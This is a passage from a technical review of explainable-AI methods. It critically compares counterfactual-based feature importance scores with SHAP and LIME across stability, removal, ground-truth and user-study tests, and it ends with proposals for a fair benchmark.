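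Counterfactuals can also change irrelevant features. A reducible counterfactual did this with $x_5$ in the original toy classifier. Requiring irreducible counterfactuals prevents this if all features are binary, but not in general. Suppose a raise of £10,000 would reverse a refusal, and so would a raise of £5,000 together with a cut in debt, but neither the smaller raise nor any cut in debt is enough alone. The second counterfactual is irreducible, yet debt is logically irrelevant because income can reverse the refusal without it. The logical standard ignores how large a change has to be, so debt might still matter to an applicant who can only get the smaller raise.

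#### Changing the game

Huang and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace the value function. Let $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$ be the minimal sets of features to change, and let $w_i$ be the number of counterfactuals that change exactly the features in $Y_i$. Their value function is

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \,\mathbb{1}[S \cap Y_i \neq \emptyset]$$

Holding even one feature of a minimal set at its current value blocks all the counterfactuals that need the whole set. So $v(S)$ measures how many counterfactuals the features in $S$ rule out. Since any member of $Y_i$ can block it, the members share the credit equally, and the score of feature $j$ is

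$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i:\, j \in Y_i} \frac{w_i}{|Y_i|}$$

Irrelevant features always score zero and relevant ones always score above zero. In a three-feature example by Huang and colleagues, all three pairs of features are minimal sets, so an unweighted score would rank the features equally. But the pairs $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,3\}$ have one, four and two counterfactuals, respectively, so features 1, 2 and 3 score 5/6, 1/2 and 1.

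Apart from a constant factor, this formula is the normalised change count over all the counterfactuals that change exactly a minimal set, so the repaired Shapley value is itself a counterfactual-based score. It has the same weakness as counting. In the original toy classifier, low income ties with the lack of security and would overtake it with more possible partners. The software of Huang and colleagues replaces $w_i$ with the share of value combinations that reverse the decision, which is 1/2 for the lack of security and 1/4 for each pair. That puts the lack of security first, but low income would still overtake it with more than four partners.

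The repair can also be slow, because it requires finding every minimal set. For decision trees, the calculation takes polynomial time and was very fast in practice. For boosted trees on a dataset of vehicles, it took several hundred thousand times as long as SHAP, even though Huang and colleagues estimated the weights from 5,000 samples per set instead of computing them exactly. The method also assumes that features are independent, so its guarantee covers combinations of values that may never occur.

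The practical effect on a ranking can be small. For one person in a dataset on repeat offending, SHAP and the new score ranked the same four features highest, but in a different order. But the similarity between the two rankings varied widely across all the people tested in that dataset.

### The defence of Shapley scores

The arithmetic in these examples is correct. Given a value function, the Shapley value is a feature's exact average contribution to it, so a defender can say that critics are asking a different question. Writing about importance in general, Raskutti and colleagues similarly treat its different meanings as separate scientific questions rather than competing estimates of one quantity.

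The bank with four features refuses 56 percent of all possible applicants but only 12.5 percent of those who are customers. Being a customer therefore lowers the expected chance of refusal, and SHAP's negative score for it is correct. Even the score of 448 for property tax correctly summarizes what the regression predicts for a set of houses, most of which could not exist.

The defence is sound, but it applies equally to almost any well-defined score. A change count, for example, correctly measures how often a particular generator changes a feature. The defence therefore gives no reason to treat SHAP as the standard for judging counts. It also doesn't help people whose question differs from the one the value function defines. A lender that picked its principal reason by absolute SHAP score would tell the applicant that being a customer caused the refusal, when it was the only thing in the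 applicant's favour. Using only positive scores would correct this case, but in the example with A and B no score is positive, so the lender would have no reason to give.

### Measuring the stability of scores

A separate question is whether a method's scores stay the same when little has changed. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, introduce the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI) to measure this. They compute the scores for an input, make a small change $\tau$, compute the scores again, and average the distance $d$ between the two sets of scores $E$ over many such changes:

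$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\bigl[d(E(x), E(\tau(x)))\bigr], \qquad \mathrm{ERI}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta(x)}$$

The index is 1 if the scores never move and approaches 0 as they move further. The small change can be noise in the input, a redundant feature, a later time step, or another version of the model from the same training run. The table gives the average drift $\Delta$ on brain recordings, smartphone records of physical activity, and electricity demand in Norway. A lower $\Delta$ means the scores are more stable.

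| Change | Brain: SHAP | Brain: permutation | Activity: SHAP | Activity: permutation | Electricity: SHAP | Electricity: permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input noise | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Redundant feature | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Next time step | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Model version | 0.84 | 0.83 | −0.29 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.93 |

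SHAP was usually more stable than permutation importance, but often only slightly. A drift of 0.95 corresponds to an index of 0.51. Sengupta and colleagues did not run LIME in this benchmark. They state only that it is sensitive to sampling noise and fails their requirement of stability under small changes to the input.

The figures should be read with caution. The −0.29 reported as a distance must be an error or a different quantity, because a distance cannot be negative. In the brain data, random scores drifted by 7.07 under noise but by only 0.004 between time steps, where SHAP's scores drifted more. Sengupta and colleagues' earlier method has a drift of exactly zero throughout, which they say follows from its construction. They also contradict themselves on permutation importance, presenting it in one example as handling redundant features well and concluding in a later proof that it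 does not.

Sengupta and colleagues acknowledge that a stable score can be useless. A method that returns the same scores for every input got a perfect index, but a model built on its top features had no predictive power ($R^2$ of about 0). Another method, which multiplies each feature's value by the model's gradient, had an index of only 0.21 between time steps, but a model built on its top features had an $R^2$ of 0.87.

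They did not test any counterfactual-based scores, which may well drift. If a small change in the applicant's data made the generator switch from changing only income to changing only debt, the change-frequency scores for income and debt would go from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a straight-line distance of 1.41 and an index of 0.41. A user could get a perfect index by freezing every feature except income, because income would then score 1 in every counterfactual the generator found.

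## Tests of which ranking is more accurate

The correct importance ranking of a real model is unknown, so every test of accuracy uses a substitute. Some tests treat a ranking as correct if changing its top features flips the prediction, and others if hiding those features lowers the model's output. Researchers also use data or models for which the correct answer is known, or test whether a ranking helps people with a task. These tests often give conflicting results, and several favour scores that use the same calculation as the test. None has yet settled whether counterfactual-based rankings are more accurate than those of SHAP and LIME.

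### Changing or freezing the top features

On their three datasets, Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues let a generator change only the first, second or third feature in LIME's or SHAP's ranking. The necessity score defined earlier is the share of the requested counterfactuals that the generator finds. For comparison, they also let it change all the features outside the top three.

On German-Credit, none of the top features had a necessity above 50 percent, and many were below 30 percent. Changing the features outside the top three together gave a necessity of almost 100 percent. Adult-Income showed the same pattern less strongly. Sufficiency was near zero on both datasets, because the generators still found nearly all the requested counterfactuals when a top feature was held fixed. Fixing all three top features made little difference.

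These results are less damning than they sound because the comparison is lopsided. German-Credit has 20 features, so the test compares changing one feature with changing 17. Suppose a credit score gives 3 points for the most important feature and 1 point for each of the other 19, and an applicant has to lose 5 points before the decision changes. Changing the top feature alone would never change the decision, but changing the 17 lowest-ranked features together easily could, even though the top feature is correctly ranked first. A fairer test would compare the top feature with one randomly chosen feature, or with each of the lower-ranked features in turn.

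LIME and SHAP also passed one part of the test, because necessity generally rose with rank. Changing their first-ranked feature usually flipped more predictions than changing their second or third. The exception was LIME's second feature on Adult-Income, which was education for most people.

On LendingClub, when the researchers requested one counterfactual per input, changing only LIME's top feature almost always produced one. For most borrowers, this feature was the loan grade. The success rate fell as they requested more counterfactuals, partly because the grade has few levels. When they requested more than four, DiCE did better with the features outside the top three.

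The experiment tested only the rankings of LIME and SHAP, so it cannot show that change counts would do better. In their 2023 paper, Albini and colleagues tested both kinds of score on home-equity, Lending Club and census data. They measured necessity by letting the generator change the top $k$ features together, and sufficiency by freezing those features. The SHAP-based scores all performed about equally well, but the change counts performed unevenly, which Albini and colleagues attribute to counting spurious changes along with necessary ones.

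Normalising the counts hardly affected the results, so the unevenness must come mainly from whether the counterfactuals were irreducible. A normalised count over irreducible counterfactuals is also a Shapley value of the prediction. Better counterfactuals most likely make change counts as accurate as SHAP, but not more accurate.

#### When the test repeats the score

*GradCFA* (2026) scores features with a counterfactual generator, then checks the scores by freezing each feature and running the same generator again, which can make the test circular. On data about obesity levels, freezing body weight, the top feature, cut the share of valid counterfactuals to 0.18. On data about fetal health, freezing either of the top two features made the generator fail. These results confirm that the generator relies on those features, but a different generator might have found other ways to flip the prediction.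 SHAP and *GradCFA* also agreed on the top feature for all three datasets in the paper, so the test supports SHAP's top feature just as much.

In the toy classifier, testing a ranking by counting how many counterfactuals disappear when a feature is frozen is completely circular. Freezing low income ($x_2$) rules out two of the three irreducible counterfactuals, and freezing the lack of security ($x_1$) rules out one. These shares, 2/3 and 1/3, are the change-frequency scores. Such a test will therefore always confirm the change-frequency ranking, unless the generator replaces the lost counterfactuals.

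A test that changes one feature at a time has the same problem, but it favours a different ranking. No ranking can do better on this test than the ranking by necessity. In the toy classifier, the test favours SHAP over the change count, because $x_1$ is the only feature that flips the prediction when changed alone, and SHAP ranks it first.

### Removing features

Removal tests do not need a generator. Conti and colleagues used two of them to compare CID, their score based on distributions of changes, with DiCE's change counts, SHAP and LIME. Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to the class it predicted, and let $d$ be the number of features. Replace the $l$ highest-ranked features with their average values in the data and call the result $\tilde{x}^{(l)}$. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in probability as $l$ grows:

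$$\frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{l=0}^{d}\bigl[f(x) - f(\tilde{x}^{(l)})\bigr]$$

The second test works in the other direction. It keeps only the $l$ highest-ranked features, replaces all the others, and calls the result $\hat{x}^{(l)}$:

$$\frac{1}{d+1}\sum_{l=0}^{d}\bigl[f(x) - f(\hat{x}^{(l)})\bigr]$$

Conti and colleagues call this sufficiency, but Kommiya Mothilal and colleagues use the same word for a different quantity, which they measure with a generator, so "removal-based sufficiency" is a safer name. A good ranking should have high comprehensiveness, because removing its top features lowers the probability quickly, and low removal-based sufficiency, because its top few features restore the probability quickly.

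The toy classifier can illustrate both tests if "removing" a feature means setting it to 0 and $f$ is the prediction. SHAP's ranking puts $x_1$ first, and removing it reverses the refusal, so five of the six terms are 1 and comprehensiveness is 5/6. The change count puts $x_2$ first, and removing it doesn't change the prediction, so the refusal is reversed only at the next step. The table averages over the possible orders of tied features.

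| Test | Change count ($x_2$ first) | SHAP ($x_1$ first) |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the top feature alone flips the prediction | No | Yes |
| Irreducible counterfactuals lost by freezing the top feature | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Removal-based sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The change count wins only the test that repeats its own formula.

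#### CID's results

Conti and colleagues ran the removal tests on a logistic regression for diabetes and a random forest for heart disease. The margins are roughly 95 percent intervals.

| Method | Diabetes: comprehensiveness | Diabetes: removal-based sufficiency | Heart: comprehensiveness | Heart: removal-based sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CID | 0.54 ± 0.26 | −0.13 ± 0.14 | 1.80 ± 0.10 | 2.21 ± 0.14 |
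| DiCE change counts | 0.05 ± 0.13 | 0.39 ± 0.28 | 1.24 ± 0.08 | 2.72 ± 0.12 |
| SHAP | 0.13 ± 0.14 | 0.37 ± 0.28 | 1.37 ± 0.07 | 2.70 ± 0.13 |
| LIME | 0.13 ± 0.13 | 0.37 ± 0.28 | 1.82 ± 0.08 | 2.27 ± 0.13 |

CID did best on diabetes, though with wide margins of error, and tied with LIME on heart disease. The change counts had the worst average in every column, although the gap to SHAP was mostly within the margins of error. CID and the change counts, the best and worst methods here, both start from DiCE's counterfactuals.

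These figures look unreliable. The printed formulas average differences between probabilities, so no value should exceed 1, but every value for heart disease does. Those values may be sums instead of averages, in which case the order of the methods would still hold. CID's margin of error for comprehensiveness on diabetes also seems too large. With 100 patients and an average of 0.54, it could be at most about ±0.14, even if the patients differed as much as the formula allows.

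CID's lead over SHAP on diabetes is also hard to explain in theory. If SHAP explains the log-odds of a logistic regression and treats the features as independent, replacing a feature with its average lowers the log-odds of the predicted class by exactly the feature's SHAP value. Removing features in order from the most positive SHAP value to the most negative therefore lowers the probability at least as fast as any other order, so no other ranking can do better on either removal test.

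CID can only have outperformed SHAP because SHAP was set up differently or because the ranking ignored the signs of its scores. Conti and colleagues ignored signs when they compared the methods' top four features. If they also did so here, features that count strongly against the predicted class would be removed early, which would raise that class's probability instead of lowering it.

CID's lead also depends on its settings. When CID used another density curve or DiCE's genetic search, its comprehensiveness on diabetes fell from 0.54 to between 0.12 and 0.16, about the same as SHAP's and LIME's scores. On heart disease it fell from 1.80 to between 1.30 and 1.38, close to SHAP's score. CID kept its advantage in removal-based sufficiency, which stayed at 0.05 or below on diabetes.

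Replacing values with averages causes problems for any method. It can produce a patient with average insulin and extreme glucose, a combination that may be absent from the model's training data, and Conti and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the results. Replacing a feature that already has its average value changes nothing, so the feature appears unimportant in these tests even if a small change to it would flip the prediction.

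### Data and models with known answers

Researchers who generate their own data know which features carry information, but a model may not use exactly those features. For example, a model might classify parcel contents as heavy or light from each parcel's gross weight and the weight of its packaging. The packaging weight alone carries no information about the contents, but a good model subtracts it from the gross weight. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

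Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how various methods score a suppressor. Their data has two classes, $-1$ and 1. The first feature is the class plus noise, and the second is only noise, with correlation $c$ between the two noise terms. If their standard deviations are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the most accurate classifier has weights in the ratio

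$$w_1 : w_2 = 1 : -\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}$$

The classifier uses the second feature, which is uninformative, whenever $c$ is not zero. SHAP, LIME and permutation importance all give that feature a nonzero score, and the nearest counterfactual changes it. In one example, with $c = 0.8$, $s_1^2 = 0.8$ and $s_2^2 = 0.5$, the shortest route to the decision boundary changes the informative and uninformative features in a ratio of about $1 : -1.01$, so the uninformative feature moves slightly further. Counting how often such counterfactuals change each feature would give both features a score of 1.

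Wilming and colleagues treat these scores as mistakes because they define an important feature as one that is statistically associated with the true outcome. If the standard is instead faithfulness to the classifier, the scores are right, because the classifier uses both features. The counterfactual-based and established rankings all fail by the first standard and all pass by the second, so the example does not show which is more accurate.

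Removal tests have a weakness. Wilming and colleagues show that removing the suppressor also makes the classifier less accurate, so a ranking that gives the suppressor importance would do well on a removal test. They suggest treating these tests as importance methods themselves.

The distinction matters most to people who want to act on a score. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) points out that counterfactuals may include suppressors, and changing these may have no effect on the real outcome. For example, if a parcel's recorded gross weight stayed the same, lighter packaging would change the model's output but not the parcel's contents. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found in simulations that SHAP, LIME and permutation importance assigned importance to suppressors. It recommends running simulations with data similar to that of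 each application.

Even when the correct ranking is known, scoring a method against it requires a rule. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) uses synthetic datasets with four features whose correct order comes from earlier research. To measure correctness, it converts the feature order for one dataset into importance values of 4, 2, 1 and 0. These values are arbitrary, since 4, 3, 2 and 1 would express the same order but give the methods different scores. Comparing ranks directly would avoid this problem.

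Few tests with known answers include a counterfactual-based score. Of those described earlier, the test by Meulemeester and colleagues mainly checked how often each feature had a nonzero score, and the one by Alfeo and Cimino relied on a decision tree's built-in importance scores, which have their own assumptions. Such tests can detect when a method assigns importance to unused features, but they are less useful for checking whether it ranks the used ones correctly.

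### Whether rankings help people

User studies avoid having to define importance by giving people a task with a right answer. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) asked participants whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature increased. Participants saw the input, the model's prediction and, except in the control group, importance scores. Each of the four groups had 20 people, who practised on 15 cases with feedback and then answered 15 without it. One group saw scores from a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature.

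Before the study, Chen and colleagues trained a machine learning model to do the same task with the same information. They use such simulations to decide which explanations are worth testing on people.

| Explanation | Simulated user, 1,000 training cases | People |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |

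LIME helped and SHAP did not, because their signs mean different things. As in the earlier loan example, the sign of SHAP's score for income depends on whether the applicant earns more or less than the background average, although a raise lowers the refusal score either way. LIME's coefficient is negative in both cases, which correctly indicates that a raise lowers the score.

SHAP was worse than LIME for predicting the effect of a change, but better for finding an error in the data. In this second task, participants had to detect whether the training data listed the average age for some high earners instead of their real ages. SHAP users were right 67.4 percent of the time and LIME users 48.0 percent, compared with 40.7 percent for people who saw only the predictions.

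Neither task included a counterfactual-based score. A change-frequency score would not help predict whether an output rises, because it has no sign. CF-SHAP's derived trend might help, since it points in the direction of the counterfactuals, but Chen and colleagues did not test it.

#### Newer studies

The dataset matters as well as the task. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 participants predict a model's decisions and then change one attribute to reverse them. Participants saw the weights of a linear approximation to the model, a decision tree, or both. Weights helped most with wine quality, where the attributes had fairly linear effects, while the decision tree helped most with mushrooms, where the effects were less linear. Reversing a decision was harder than predicting one. The explanations covered the whole model rather than single decisions, so the results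 do not rank LIME, SHAP and change counts, but they suggest that a test on one dataset could easily produce the wrong ranking.

*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) gave a similar prediction task to two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Given only SHAP scores, they correctly predicted the effect of a change in 53 percent of 120 judgments. The possible answers were "higher", "lower" and "similar", and always answering "higher" would have been right 47 percent of the time, which was also GPT-4o's accuracy. Newer models might make better use of the same scores, but the result fits the human study.

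In *XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026), a language model rates explanations from SHAP, LIME, DiCE, permutation importance and partial dependence plots for qualities such as clarity and faithfulness. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with people's ratings. This shows that the language model can predict what people think of an explanation, but not that the explanation is accurate, because a clear and convincing ranking can still be wrong about the model it explains. *XAI-ARENA* also rated DiCE's counterfactuals rather than importance scores derived from them.

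### What a fair comparison would need

A better test would first state the question each ranking is meant to answer. In the toy classifier, $x_1$ is the feature that can reverse this refusal alone, but $x_2$ appears in the most irreducible counterfactuals. Researchers should score each ranking on its own question and report separately how well it answers the others.

The correct answers for these tests should come from the model itself. With 20 yes-or-no features there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, few enough for a computer to run a small model on all of them. Researchers could then find every irreducible counterfactual and calculate the exact Shapley values for any background. For larger models, exact solvers like the one Ignatiev and colleagues used can check at least some of the answers. Neither approach would use the generator that produced the scores, so the tests would not be circular.

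The comparison should also separate errors caused by the formula from errors caused by the counterfactuals. This requires computing change counts and Shapley values from the same counterfactuals, with several generators, both before and after undoing unnecessary changes. If a change count fails with DiCE's random search but succeeds with an exact set of counterfactuals, the generator caused the failure. If it fails with both, the formula is wrong for the question. This happens when a change count is used to find the feature that can reverse the toy refusal on its own.

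Each method should be run repeatedly with different random seeds and compared with a random ranking, which shows what chance alone would achieve. If a test changes the top three features, the benchmark should change three randomly chosen features, not the remaining 17.

The tests should also include people, some of whom see counterfactual-based scores. Participants could predict the effect of a change in one task and choose a change that reverses the decision in another. The groups would have to be larger than those of Chen and colleagues, whose margins of error for the importance scores ranged from 6 to 12 percentage points. Halving those margins would take about 80 people per group instead of 20.
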